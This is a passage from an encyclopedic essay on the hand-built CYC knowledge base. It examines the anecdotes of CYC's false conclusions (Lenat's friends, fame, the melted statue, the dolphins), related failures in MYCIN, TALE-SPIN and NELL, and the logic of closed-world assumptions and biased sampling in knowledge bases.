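# Failures of hand-built knowledge bases: false generalisations in CYC and the problem of unstated background assumptions

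## Expert systems, common sense and the CYC project

A knowledge base is a store of statements about the world in a formal language, from which a computer program draws conclusions. CYC, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", is the largest attempt to write a knowledge base of common sense by hand. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge that a writer assumes any reader already has. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984, hoping to prevent the absurd mistakes that computer programs made in cases outside their speciality. According to a well-known anecdote, CYC later wrongly concluded that people in general are famous, because most of the people entered in it were.

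### A very small knowledge base

Suppose a knowledge base holds only four assertions. An assertion is one statement, either a particular fact or a general rule.

- Napoleon is a general.
- Wellington is a general.
- Every general is a person.
- Every person has a mother.

The first two are facts and the last two are rules, which a programmer would write in if-then form, such as "if x is a general, then x is a person". A program called the inference engine derives new statements from the stored ones. When a user asks whether Wellington has a mother, the engine finds no such statement in the store, so it chains the rules together to conclude that Wellington is a general, therefore a person, and therefore has a mother. The builders recorded this property once, for the class of persons, and it passes down to every subclass and member through what AI researchers call inheritance.

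Inheritance makes it conceivable to write down common sense. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave an example in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). CYC can work out that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals, though no one told it that moose are not mice. Its builders had linked it to the Linnaean classification of living things and added a single rule, which was to assume that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

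All these steps are deductions, so if the assertions are true, the conclusion must be true. Generalising goes from the members to the class instead, and does not guarantee a true conclusion. An engine that generalised from the small store above would find only two people, both generals, and conclude that every person is a general. This conclusion is false even though all four assertions are true, because the two people in the store are not typical of people.

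### Brittleness

Lenat hoped to improve expert systems, which are collections of if-then rules that capture what a specialist knows about a narrow subject. *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, an undated talk he gave in the 1980s, describes how engineers built them. They interviewed an expert, got a rough version running quickly, waited for a wrong answer, asked the expert what had gone wrong, and added a rule. This worked well within the subject, but outside it the programs were brittle and failed absurdly on cases the builders had not foreseen.

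Lenat's favourite illustration appears in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to build one of the first expert systems. They imagined a program for skin diseases that is given a rusty old car and diagnoses measles from the red patches on its bodywork. Presumably, a rule links reddish spots to measles, and nothing in the program restricts the rule to living things because no doctor would think to describe a car to the program.

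The story is an illustration and probably not a record of an actual session. Its details vary between tellings. In the talk, the patient is a broken bicycle and the disease is meningitis, but the Los Angeles Times (2002) later retold it with a burned-out car as the patient.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had a better example, because it concerned a real program and a question a real user might ask it. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) examined MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. MYCIN asked the physician about the patient's symptoms and laboratory tests, compared the answers with the pattern in each of its rules, and carried out the action attached to any rule that matched. Within its field it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists.

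McCarthy then supposed that a user reports cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would most likely have died of the diarrhoea, which needs its own treatment. McCarthy used the case to show that MYCIN could not detect the limits of its competence. Earlier in the lecture, McCarthy had listed what the program could have information about. The list included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. McCarthy did not connect this omission to the cholera case, but a program with no concept of death cannot represent the possibility that a patient may die before a treatment has finished working.

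The cholera answer is more troubling than the car one because it looks competent. When a user typed in a bacterium that was missing from its list, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", so the user knew there was a problem. It gave no such warning in the cholera case. McCarthy defined brittle programs as ones that are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limitations. He still thought that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some; a physician, for example, would know to treat the diarrhoea. He left open whether even so narrow a program needed common sense to be useful.

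### Lenat's thesis

Lenat was much less willing to leave common sense to the user. The project's founding paper, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), distinguished the facts printed in an encyclopedia from those its writers take for granted, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. Expert systems lacked both, but the unstated facts were harder to supply because they were written down almost nowhere. A program without them would keep failing however much medical knowledge its builders added.

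This knowledge was entered by hand, although a program that could read or learn for itself would have needed far less labour. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, a progress report published eleven years into the work, argued that both alternatives were circular. A program needs common sense before it can read, but reading was supposed to supply that common sense. For example, the sentences "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box" have the same grammar, so readers rely on the usual sizes of boxes and pens to tell that the first pen is an enclosure and the second a writing tool. Lenat thought learning had the same problem, because people learn at the edge of what they already know, and a nearly empty program knows too little to build on. He proposed to "prime the pump" with about a million handwritten assertions, after which reading and learning could take over, beginning in the mid-1990s.

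The thesis is therefore that programs fail because they lack what a writer assumes the reader knows, and that people must enter this knowledge by hand before a program can acquire the rest for itself. This is narrower than the claim that programs need knowledge, which few people disputed by then. The first part of the thesis could be true even if the second is false. Lenat also held that word statistics could not settle questions like the one about the pen, a view that has held up poorly. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), a proposal written in part by former CYC researchers, grants that language models trained on text do very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world. Even in 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that they had more evidence for some of their claims than for others. They called it a "principle" that expert performance depends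 on specific knowledge, but only a "hypothesis" that coping with the unexpected depends on broad general knowledge.

The founding paper illustrates its intended remedy with a rule that an expert gives a medical program: if the doctor asks whether the patient has X, and the patient answers yes, then the patient has X. The rule works well until X is something patients sometimes lie about, such as a family history of insanity. An engineer then adds an "unless" clause, and later another for the next embarrassing topic. The program cannot foresee these exceptions because "asked in interview" is an arbitrary symbol to it. Lenat and colleagues showed this by rewriting the rule in the form the machine stores: if the result of F083 was D, conclude F002.

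In an expert system built on CYC, the expert would first have to classify an interview question as a kind of querying, which is a kind of communicating. The general entry for communicating already lists the conditions for success: the listener can understand the speaker, and the speaker wants to get the message across. Another entry covers remembering, and requires that the memory be accurate. The inference engine gathers these conditions by inheritance and negates each one to produce a list of ways the rule can fail. The patient may not have understood the question, may not have wanted to give the true answer, or may have misremembered it, or the doctor may have misheard.

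This design is attractive, and it illustrates Lenat's aim better than the car example does. Someone still has to foresee that speakers may not want to tell the truth, but only once, for communication in general, and the condition then applies to every rule that involves a question. Lenat and colleagues added that a longer search would turn up further conditions, each less likely than the last, and that no description of a complicated real-world action could ever be complete.

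### From the encyclopedia to what it leaves out

The plan in 1985 was to work through a one-volume desk encyclopedia. The core team would encode about 400 articles, as different from one another as possible. A larger staff of 10 to 50 people would then add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying the most similar existing entry and editing it. For example, they would base the entry for Britannia metal on the one for pewter.

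The first article was about coke, the fuel. Its three sentences describe coke as hard, grey, porous and rich in carbon, and explain that it remains after bituminous coal is heated without air and that blast furnaces use it to extract metal from ore. The team put these facts into a frame, a record with named slots for colour, hardness, ingredients and so on. They then moved each fact up to the most general class for which it held. Most of their original facts about smelting applied to chemical processes in general, and nearly all of their description of irrigation moved to "transporting".

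The team then went back over the article and wrote down its author's unstated assumptions. One was that if you split a piece of coke, each half is still coke. Another was that a fuel stores energy for release at another time or place, and that releasing the energy typically consumes the fuel. A third was that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more to them than the materials. The article doesn't explain why anyone would turn coal into coke. The team had not expected so many of the assumptions to be about economics and human motives.

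A pair of sentences that McCarthy had shown the CYC team required more background knowledge: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon, though this is never stated. To make the same inference, a program needs to know that people live for a single unbroken stretch of time, that only the living can be saddened, and that they must first hear the news. To explain why Wellington would have heard, the team ended up encoding the publicity that surrounds famous people, and then the curiosity and self-importance that lead people to pass news along.

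Each presumed fact rests on others, so the procedure might never have ended. Lenat and colleagues reported that in practice it stopped fairly soon, at primitive facts about motives, economics and everyday physics. In the autumn of 1985, the average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that the rate would fall to about one entry for every ten articles after a few thousand articles had been entered. They said that a failure to converge would also be an interesting finding about common sense.

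By 1995 Lenat's account of the project no longer mentioned the encyclopedia and treated the presumptions as the main product. The progress report gives sample assertions that no encyclopedia would print, such as that people do not eat in their sleep, and that a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not. Lenat described the work as automating "the white space in documents". He pointed out that most of these assertions hold only by default. Some are false during heart surgery, for example, so the builders had begun to sort them into contexts that share the same assumptions. In a later column for Cognitive World, Lenat wrote that CYC contained 15 million things, relatively few of them specific facts.

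### Forty years of the project

CYC started in July 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's "fifth-generation" computer programme. From January 1995 a separate company, Cycorp, led by Lenat, continued the work. About ten years later it had 54 employees besides Lenat, and according to Wood's *The Cost of Common Sense*, it sold services mainly to pay for the research.

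Most of the figures for the project's size and cost come from Lenat or Cycorp. Two come from outside the project, one from a 2002 profile in Stanford Magazine and one from *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a long critical history by the essayist Yuxi Liu.

| Year | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 150 person-years planned for the bulk of the data entry | Project: Lenat and colleagues |
| 1995 | 100 person-years spent; 100,000 concepts; 1 million handwritten assertions | Company: Lenat |
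| 2002 | 600 person-years; $60 million | Press: Stanford Magazine |
| 2023 | 2,000 person-years | Company side: *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* |
| 2025 | 2,000 person-years; $200 million; 30 million assertions | Outside: *Obituary for Cyc* |

The outside figures are probably not fully independent, since Liu gives the same person-year total as the company. Cycorp reports only "hundreds of millions" in research and development spending, which is at least compatible with Liu's estimate. The number of assertions is a poor measure of how much CYC can infer, as Lenat himself insisted. One rule that different professions rarely overlap, together with a thousand entries such as "surgeons are doctors", replaces a million separate statements about pairs such as surgeons and masons.

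In the 1980s talk, Lenat expected the work to take ten years and about 250 person-years, after which programs would learn for themselves. The 2023 paper puts the labour behind the current knowledge base at about 2,000 person-years, eight times his estimate, by a team of logicians and programmers over four decades. Software helped them, for instance by warning them when a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one.

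Outsiders had only limited access to CYC's knowledge base. Cycorp released a free portion, OpenCyc, in 2002. The last version, from 2012, contained about 239,000 concepts and two million facts, but those facts mostly recorded which class belongs to which and included little of CYC's common sense knowledge. The company withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people were mistaking it for the full CYC system.

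A push to commercialise CYC through a company named Lucid had come the year before. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described how CYC flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisation chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and CYC had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

Lenat died in 2023. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2023) called the method a very classic one, which Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised in outline. In 2025 Liu judged that the project had failed, because the take-off that Lenat kept predicting never came. Cycorp is still in business in 2026. On its website, under the heading *The Next Generation of AI*, it offers companies an "Enterprise Knowledge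 Layer" that records what experienced employees know before they retire or leave. It also sells products for hospital operations and supply chains.

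## False conclusions reported from CYC and similar programs

By the mid-1990s CYC had drawn millions of conclusions from its assertions, and outsiders had heard of perhaps half a dozen that were false or odd. Writers on AI have repeated those few ever since. CYC supposedly concluded that every human being was a friend of Doug Lenat and that a melted statue was still a statue, and asked whether a man was still a person while he shaved. Later it suggested that al Qaeda might attack the Hoover Dam with dolphins. It also supposedly concluded that most people were famous. That story is probably the best known and has the weakest source.

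The programs in these stories made similar-sounding mistakes for different reasons. One generalised from people who were not typical. Others applied a sound rule to a case its author had never considered, lacked a fact that a child could have supplied, or treated a word with two meanings as if it had one. These differences matter for Lenat's thesis because entering more common sense would fix only some of these errors.

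### Friends of Doug Lenat, and the famous

*Silicon Babies* (Wallich, Scientific American, December 1991) reports that CYC had concluded "from everybody it knew about" that every human being was a friend of Lenat. Lenat hoped that CYC would hold about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, and Wallich added that the extra knowledge might also end such embarrassing mistakes.

The cause is in those five words. The people in the knowledge base presumably included the project's staff and their acquaintances, and someone had recorded that they were Lenat's friends. Each of these assertions was true, but people connected with a research project are unrepresentative of people in general, and adding more of them would only have made the false conclusion look better supported.

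How CYC generalised from the people in its store to all people is less clear, since an engine that only deduces could not have done so. One possible route is through EURISKO, a program that Lenat wrote before CYC to discover new ideas in fields such as number theory and the design of fleets for a war game. As he described it in 1983, EURISKO applied a particular rule when it had just found the first few examples of a concept. It picked a typical example, listed that example's properties, and conjectured that every example shared them. In the war game, it then tested the conjectures in more simulated battles and kept only those that survived. Applied to the concept "person" in a store full of Lenat's friends, the same rule would produce the error that Wallich reported, and CYC had no way to test the conjecture on people outside the store. This explanation is a reconstruction, and Wallich's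 remark does not show that CYC used such a rule.

The account of what the store contained is also slightly puzzling, because in 1985 the team was already encoding what a program must know about Napoleon and Wellington, who could not have been friends of Lenat's. Those notes may not yet have become entries for people, the program may have looked only at the living, or someone may have tidied up the story.

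The story that CYC concluded everyone is famous has no source comparable to Wallich, and no account of it from Lenat or anyone else who worked on CYC has turned up. It is plausible because the project started from an encyclopedia, and people mostly get into encyclopedias by being famous. But that conclusion might come from a knowledge base containing mainly generals and emperors, whereas the conclusion that everyone is Lenat's friend would need one containing mainly his colleagues. CYC could have made both mistakes some years apart. It is just as possible that somebody changed the friends story for an audience that might not know who Lenat was. Until a better source appears, it is safer to use the fame story to illustrate how such errors can arise than to report it as something CYC did.

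### Sound rules in the wrong place

In *The Know-It-All Machine*, a 2001 article for the magazine Lingua Franca, the journalist Clive Thompson reported that CYC "apparently believed" a bronze statue would remain a statue after someone had melted it into slag. According to Thompson, the builders had told CYC that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid, and CYC had extended this from the metal to the statue. Nothing in its knowledge base blocked this step, because nobody had thought it necessary to mention that a statue has to keep more or less its original form.

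The rule about bronze is correct. CYC's builders began writing such rules with their first encyclopedia article, when they noted that each half of a split piece of coke is still coke. These rules hold for materials but fail for most things people make from them. The builders knew the difference. Hiltzik (2001), in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, reported as one of CYC's achievements that it could tell a piece of wood, which you can smash into smaller pieces of wood, from a table, which you cannot smash into smaller tables. Thompson reported the statue error, a failure on nearly the same point, in the same year. CYC may have needed separate assertions for smashing and melting, or the error may have been an old one by the time Thompson wrote about it.

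Lenat himself told the razor story in *The Machine That Changed the World*, an early-1990s television series about computers. A reader's comment on a blog post about *Obituary for Cyc* gives the details. CYC's knowledge base included the facts that people shave and that they have no electrical parts. CYC also treated an electric shaver in someone's hand as in some sense part of that person. Lenat said that CYC was "in a sense" asking, "Is Fred still a person while he's shaving?"

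CYC's builders probably let a shaver count as part of Fred because this helps the program infer where the shaver is. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) notes that every reader infers that if George Bush is in Washington, so is his foot, but a computer cannot do this unaided. Builders need a similar inference for the things people carry. When Fred walks into the kitchen with the shaver, the shaver goes there too, and treating it as part of him gives that result without a separate rule. But the same treatment leads to false conclusions about what people are made of. This explanation is a guess, since Lenat's reported words describe what CYC contained, not why the builders had entered it.

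In the razor case, unlike the others, CYC found that its assertions conflicted and produced a question for a human to settle. It did not conclude that Fred had stopped being a person, though retellings tend to lose this difference. The wording of the question may well be Lenat's, given his "in a sense", because CYC worked in a formal language and probably produced something far less quotable. The evidence is also thin, because the quotation comes from a viewer's comment. Another reader replied that they had remembered the same strange conclusion for many years after watching the programme.

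Wallich's article also describes a false conclusion from a different program, which is easy to mistake for one of CYC's because Lenat's friends appear in the same article. A researcher who worked on programs that understand language represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". His program also had a rule that anyone who falls into a river drowns if they cannot swim and have no friends to rescue them. The program concluded that gravity had drowned, because gravity has no arms or legs to swim with and no friends to rescue it.

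The program was TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan wrote at Yale in the mid-1970s, years before CYC existed. It made up short animal fables by giving characters goals and working out the consequences of their actions. In this fable, Henry Ant walks to a river bank where his friend Bill Bird is sitting, slips, and falls in. Meehan published the failure himself, and his explanation includes a step that Wallich's summary leaves out. TALE-SPIN had a general rule that whoever moves something to a place ends up there too. This is true when a bird carries an ant across a river, but the program had recorded that gravity moved Henry into the water. It therefore placed gravity in the water too, and inferred from its rule about drowning that gravity had drowned.

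Adding a missing fact can correct one false conclusion but leave the underlying error in place. All three of these cases could be described as missing facts. CYC lacked the fact that statues need a shape, and TALE-SPIN lacked the fact that forces of nature cannot drown. If Meehan had only told TALE-SPIN that gravity cannot drown, this fable would have come out right, but the program would still have represented gravity as being in the river, where other rules about things that get wet or float away could apply to it. Instead, he changed how the program represented falling, so that gravity applied a force to Henry rather than taking him somewhere. The rule about movers then no longer applied to gravity. This removed a whole family of errors, which no single fact about drowning could have done.

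### Dolphins, loans and soup

Dana Hawkins reported in U.S. News & World Report of 7 April 2003 that CYC, when applied to the Hoover Dam, hypothesised a school of 1,000 dolphins that al Qaeda had trained to carry explosives. Cycorp had a $9.8 million grant from the Information Awareness Office, a branch of the US Defense Department, and had entered a large amount of material on past terrorist attacks, tactics and weapons into CYC. The program combined this material with its common-sense knowledge to propose attacks that security staff might want to guard against. The political blog Daily Kos reprinted Hawkins's short item in 2008.

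Hawkins did not report who told the story or how CYC arrived at the dolphins, so any account of the cause is guesswork. Each part of the idea makes some sense, since people can train dolphins, dolphins can carry things, and a dam has water behind it. CYC may have lacked the fact that this water is a freshwater lake in a desert, that al Qaeda had no dolphins, or that someone would notice a thousand of them arriving by road. Any one of these gaps would explain the suggestion, but CYC could also have had all these facts and no good way of judging how improbable they made the plan.

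The dolphin scenario was also only a hypothesis, which is weaker than a conclusion. Cycorp wanted CYC to think of attacks that had not occurred to people, and a program that never proposed anything absurd would probably miss some real threats too. Lenat compared it to a person of average intelligence with "a vast amount of time and patience". Hawkins also reported that CYC had predicted, six months before it happened, that someone might send anthrax through the post. Hawkins did not say how many scenarios CYC produced, which makes both results hard to judge. If there were only ten, the anthrax prediction was remarkable and the dolphin scenario was worrying, but if there were ten thousand, neither means much.

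Hawkins ended with a question CYC once asked, "Am I human?" CYC lacked a fact about itself and asked for it, which is how its builders wanted it to handle gaps, so the question hardly counts as an error.

Programs that do not ask questions are more dangerous. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* reprints part of Thompson's article about an expert system for car loans, which approved a loan to an 18-year-old who claimed twenty years of job experience. Its builders had not programmed it to compare the two numbers. Thompson called the example famous but did not identify the lender or the program, so the evidence for it is about as weak as for the car with measles, although a business might plausibly make this mistake. Lenat told Hiltzik that CYC could catch a similar error by using the rule that people must reach a certain age before they are hired to spot wrong dates of birth in payroll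 records.

TALE-SPIN provides a much better documented example. In an earlier version of the fable about Henry Ant, Henry fell into the river and drowned while his good friend Bill Bird sat on the bank and did nothing. Meehan had expected Henry to call for help. But he had just added a rule that being in water prevents speech, and the program had no rule that Bill would notice a friend in the river without being told. Once Meehan added that rule, Bill saw Henry and rescued him. The example shows that adding a reasonable piece of common sense can make a program's output worse if a companion fact that people rely on is still missing.

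The clearest report of a fact missing from CYC comes from a critic, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who questioned the program for two and a half hours with a CYC engineer present. Pratt complained that CYC knew that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but did not know that you die without food. Unlike most people who tell these stories, he was in the room and had no stake in the project. Hiltzik dates the session to 1984, the year the project began, but Stanford Magazine's date of 1994 must be right.

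Even so, the food fact may have been in the store all along. Pratt told Hiltzik that questions such as "Can people run?" seemed to tie CYC up in a search through its database, and he concluded that "Cyc didn't know what it knew". Cycorp's programmers later told him that they had fixed the flaw. A user cannot easily tell whether a fact is missing or the program has failed to find it. The difference matters greatly to the builders, because adding assertions fills a gap but gives a failing search more to look through.

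### Internet cookies

In 2010, Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), a program that read web pages to fill its own knowledge base instead of relying on hand entry. It started with a few examples of each category, looked for the phrases that surrounded them in text, and used those phrases to find new members.

In *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010), Steve Lohr of the New York Times described errors in NELL's category of baked goods. NELL did well with pies, breads, cakes and cookies, but then added "Internet cookies", the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Because it had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", it concluded from "I deleted my files" that files were probably baked goods too. Mitchell called the result an "avalanche of mistakes". He corrected the entry by hand and had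 NELL learn the category again.

The leader of the NELL project explained that an ambiguous word, "cookies", caused this error. Nothing NELL had read was false. People do bake cookies and do delete them, but NELL treated the two as one kind of thing. The error then spread because NELL used its own conclusions as evidence for further ones. CYC's conclusion about Lenat's friends could have done similar damage if CYC had stored it and reasoned from it, but Wallich does not report that it did.

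The hand entry that made the project so slow also gave CYC some protection against errors of this type. Its engineers gave each meaning of a word its own symbol, so turkey the bird and Turkey the country, an example Hawkins mentions, never shared an entry. Hiltzik describes a demonstration for a Defense Department project in which an engineer told CYC that they would be discussing anthrax. CYC asked whether this meant the bacterium, the disease or the heavy metal band. When the engineer asked how toxic the bacterium was to people, CYC replied that it assumed this meant human beings, since People magazine would not make sense. The answer was good, but no human listener would have thought of the magazine. Separate symbols kept the ambiguity out of the knowledge base, but the program still had to resolve it when interpreting English.

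### How far to trust the stories

Some of these stories have much better evidence than others, and the most repeated are not necessarily the best supported. The best explanations come from programmers who wrote about bugs in two of their own programs, neither of which is CYC.

| Case | Program | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is Lenat's friend | CYC | Unrepresentative examples | Wallich names the cause; the steps are a reconstruction |
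| Most people are famous | CYC | Unrepresentative examples | None from the project |
| Melted statue | CYC | Rule outside its unstated conditions | Thompson's explanation, at second hand |
| Fred and the razor | CYC | Rule outside its unstated conditions | Lenat's account, as a viewer quotes it |
| Gravity drowns | TALE-SPIN | Rule outside its unstated conditions | Meehan's own explanation and repair |
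| Bill ignores Henry | TALE-SPIN | Missing fact | Meehan's own explanation and repair |
| Dolphins at the dam | CYC | Missing fact, or poor judgement of likelihood | Reconstruction only |
| Soup but not starvation | CYC | Missing fact, or failed search | Pratt's report of his session |
| Loan to an 18-year-old | Unnamed | Missing fact | Thompson's retelling |
| Internet cookies | NELL | Ambiguous word | Mitchell's explanation, through Lohr |

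Several of the CYC stories also reached the public as signs of progress. Lenat told the razor story, and he is the most likely source for the stories about the friends and the dolphins, since Wallich's remark directly follows Lenat's forecast and Hawkins quotes nobody else. In his account, CYC asked about Fred because it had combined several pieces of knowledge and detected that they did not fit. That is a real advance on MYCIN, which recommended its two weeks of tetracycline without any sign of trouble. Wallich suggested that more facts might correct the mistake about friends, and Hawkins introduced the dolphin story by saying that CYC was still a work in progress. Such anecdotes help a project because the mistakes they admit are endearing and the remedy is to continue the work.

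This affects which stories survive, though it doesn't make them untrue. People repeat errors that are funny and that someone has already caught. If CYC had ever concluded that an industrial solvent was safe to heat, the mistake would have been more dangerous but less entertaining, and nobody would have offered it to a reporter. Errors that no one noticed could not be reported either.

The stories don't show how often CYC was wrong. Lenat and colleagues reported that by 1995 it had inferred and stored millions of assertions beyond the handwritten ones, and half a dozen anecdotes about a store of that size are compatible with almost any error rate. NELL illustrates how misleading a famous example can be, because its researchers did estimate its accuracy. Lohr reported that it had learned 390,000 facts with an estimated accuracy of 87 per cent, which implies about 50,000 false ones, yet hardly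 anyone remembers any error except the one about cookies. No comparable figure existed for CYC. In 2015, three decades into the project, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it contained or could do.

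## Generalising from an unrepresentative database

In the stories about fame and about Lenat's friends, a program treats the proportion of people in its knowledge base who have a property as the proportion in the world. The two proportions match only if having the property does not affect a person's chance of being in the knowledge base.

### How large the error can be

Let F stand for being famous. A program can count P(F | recorded), the share of famous people among those with entries, but its conclusion is about P(F), the share among all people. Bayes' rule connects them:

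P(F | recorded) = P(recorded | F) P(F) / [P(recorded | F) P(F) + P(recorded | not F) P(not F)]

Here P(recorded | F) is the probability that a famous person has an entry, and P(recorded | not F) is the probability that anyone else does. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is famous, and that the probability of having an entry is 0.5 for a famous person and 0.000001 for anyone else. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.0001, or 0.00005. The denominator is 0.00005 + 0.000001 × 0.9999, or about 0.000051. P(F | recorded) is therefore about 98 per cent, although P(F) is 0.01 per cent.

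Suppose a world of 8 billion people has 800,000 famous ones, and the database has entries for 400,000 of them but for only about 8,000 of the others. Even if every entry is correct, a program that estimates the share of famous people from this database will get a figure almost 10,000 times too high. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If ordinary people were ten times as likely to have entries, 83 per cent of the people in the database would still be famous.

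Adding more entries of the same kind does not correct the false figure. If the builders double both probabilities, the database holds 800,000 famous people and 16,000 others, and the famous still make up 98 per cent. A statistician who treated the entries as a random sample of humanity would calculate a smaller margin of error as the database grew, about 3 percentage points for 100 entries and 0.3 points for 10,000. A program that reported its own confidence would therefore give a higher value for the same false figure. Once every famous person had an entry, the builders could add only ordinary people, but they would need to add 800,000 of them to bring the famous share down to half.

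The program can correct its estimate if it is given the probability that a person from each group was included in the store. Dividing each group's count by that probability turns 400,000 into 800,000 and 8,000 into 8 billion, which recovers the true share. The correction requires only the ratio of the two probabilities, here 500,000 to one, and a rough guess is good enough for most purposes. A ratio ten times too low gives an estimate of 0.1 per cent and one ten times too high gives 0.001 per cent, but both are far closer to the true share than 98 per cent. The correction fails if ordinary people had no chance of being included, because the store then contains none to scale up.

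Some direct evidence shows that CYC's database was skewed in this way, though towards its own staff rather than the famous. *Searching for Common Sense*, by Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, written about twenty years into the project, describes a program that searched the web for facts to add to CYC. The program searched for the members of each class that appeared in the most assertions, on the theory that these were the most interesting. For the class of persons, it tended to pick the Cycorp employees who wrote the entries, ahead of heads of state. This concerns how much CYC contained about each person, not how many people of each kind it contained, but it makes the story about Lenat's friends easier to believe.

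Matuszek and colleagues planned to choose people by their number of Google results instead. That would probably have found more facts, but a program that generalised from the people at the top of the new list would have made the mistake about fame instead of the one about friends.

### What to conclude from a missing fact

A program also needs a convention for facts missing from its database. Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, printed 1978) gave the two main conventions their standard definitions, describing them as ways of answering questions. Under the open-world assumption, a program accepts only what it can prove, and anything it can neither prove nor disprove is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats any positive fact it cannot prove as false. If an airline's database has no entry connecting flight 103 with Toulouse, the program concludes that the flight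 does not go there.

Reiter's example of a school shows why the closed-world assumption is useful. The database lists four teachers, three students, and four facts about who teaches whom. A user asks which teachers do not teach student B. The obvious answer is the two teachers with no entry linking them to B, but an open-world engine returns nobody, because it cannot prove that any teacher does not teach B. To answer all such questions, the builders would have to enter eight negative facts as well as the four positive ones, and in a realistic database the ratio of negative to positive facts would be much higher.

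The closed-world assumption supplies those negative facts without anyone having to enter them, but Reiter noted that it presumes total knowledge of the subject. He thought this reasonable for most applications. It is reasonable for an airline, which decides which flights exist, but the compilers of a biographical database have no control over who has lived or what they did.

The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a store contains only the statement that the keys are in the kitchen or in the hall. The engine cannot prove that they are in the kitchen, so it concludes that they are not. It does the same for the hall, and the two conclusions together contradict the statement. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent store if none of its statements contains such alternatives.

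Another assumption, which Reiter (1981) called domain closure in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, matters more for the fame story. It says that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Its effect is easy to confuse with that of the closed-world assumption, so it helps to apply both to the earlier database of two generals, Napoleon and Wellington, without its rule about mothers.

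| Question | Open world | Closed world only | Domain closure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was Wellington a father? | Unknown | No | Unknown | No |
| Is every person a general? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Has there ever been a woman? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Every definite answer in the table is false. Under the closed-world assumption, the engine concludes that Wellington had no sons, because nobody entered his two. This assumption alone does not let it conclude that everyone is a general, since there may be people the store does not name. Domain closure rules such people out, so the engine checks only the two men it has and concludes that everyone is a general. If the builders restore the rule about mothers, domain closure also leads the engine to conclude that Napoleon's mother was either Napoleon or Wellington.

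The closed-world assumption alone would therefore not lead to the conclusion that everyone is famous, because it treats anyone not recorded as famous as not famous. Domain closure, which takes the people in the store to be all the people there are, would lead to that conclusion if every one of them were listed as famous. With domain closure, an engine that only deduces could also have reached the conclusion about Lenat's friends without a rule for generalising, such as EURISKO's. Nothing shows that CYC made this assumption.

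The open-world assumption blocks all these false conclusions, but it also blocks useful ones. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how to find out what a knowledge base is missing, gives a sample entry for Marie Curie that lists one citizenship, Polish, and two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal. Asked whether she was Australian, a closed-world engine correctly answers no, while an open-world engine cannot determine the answer. But the closed-world engine would also wrongly answer no if asked whether she was French or whether she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

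Most large knowledge bases drawn from the web therefore make the open-world assumption, and some let their builders mark particular lists as complete. If the list of Curie's students is marked complete and Louis de Broglie is not on it, the engine can infer that she did not supervise him. It still cannot rule out that she won awards missing from the database.

None of this prevents a program from generalising wrongly. Under the open-world assumption, the program treats its list of people as possibly incomplete, but it still has to guess what the missing people are like, and the easiest guess is that they resemble the people on the list.

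### Mining rules from stored facts

Programs now make such guesses on a large scale. One of the best known is AMIE, which searches a knowledge base for general rules and uses them to predict missing facts. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) gives a typical example, the rule that if a person lives in a certain place, their spouse lives there too. AMIE builds rules by adding one condition at a time. It discards any rule that covers less than 1 per cent of the known facts of the kind the rule predicts, because further conditions can only reduce that coverage.

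Deciding which rules to believe is difficult. In *AMIE*, Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues sorted a rule's predictions by whether they are true in the world and whether the knowledge base already contains the answer. A useful rule makes many new predictions that are true and few that are false. But nobody has checked the new predictions, and the knowledge base contains almost no negative facts that could serve as counterexamples.

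One of the rules AMIE found was that people live in the country of which they are citizens. Here it is applied to five invented people:

| Person | Citizen of | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Austria | Austria |
| Bruno | Brazil | Brazil |
| Chloe | Canada | France |
| Dinesh | India | No entry |
| Emi | Japan | No entry |

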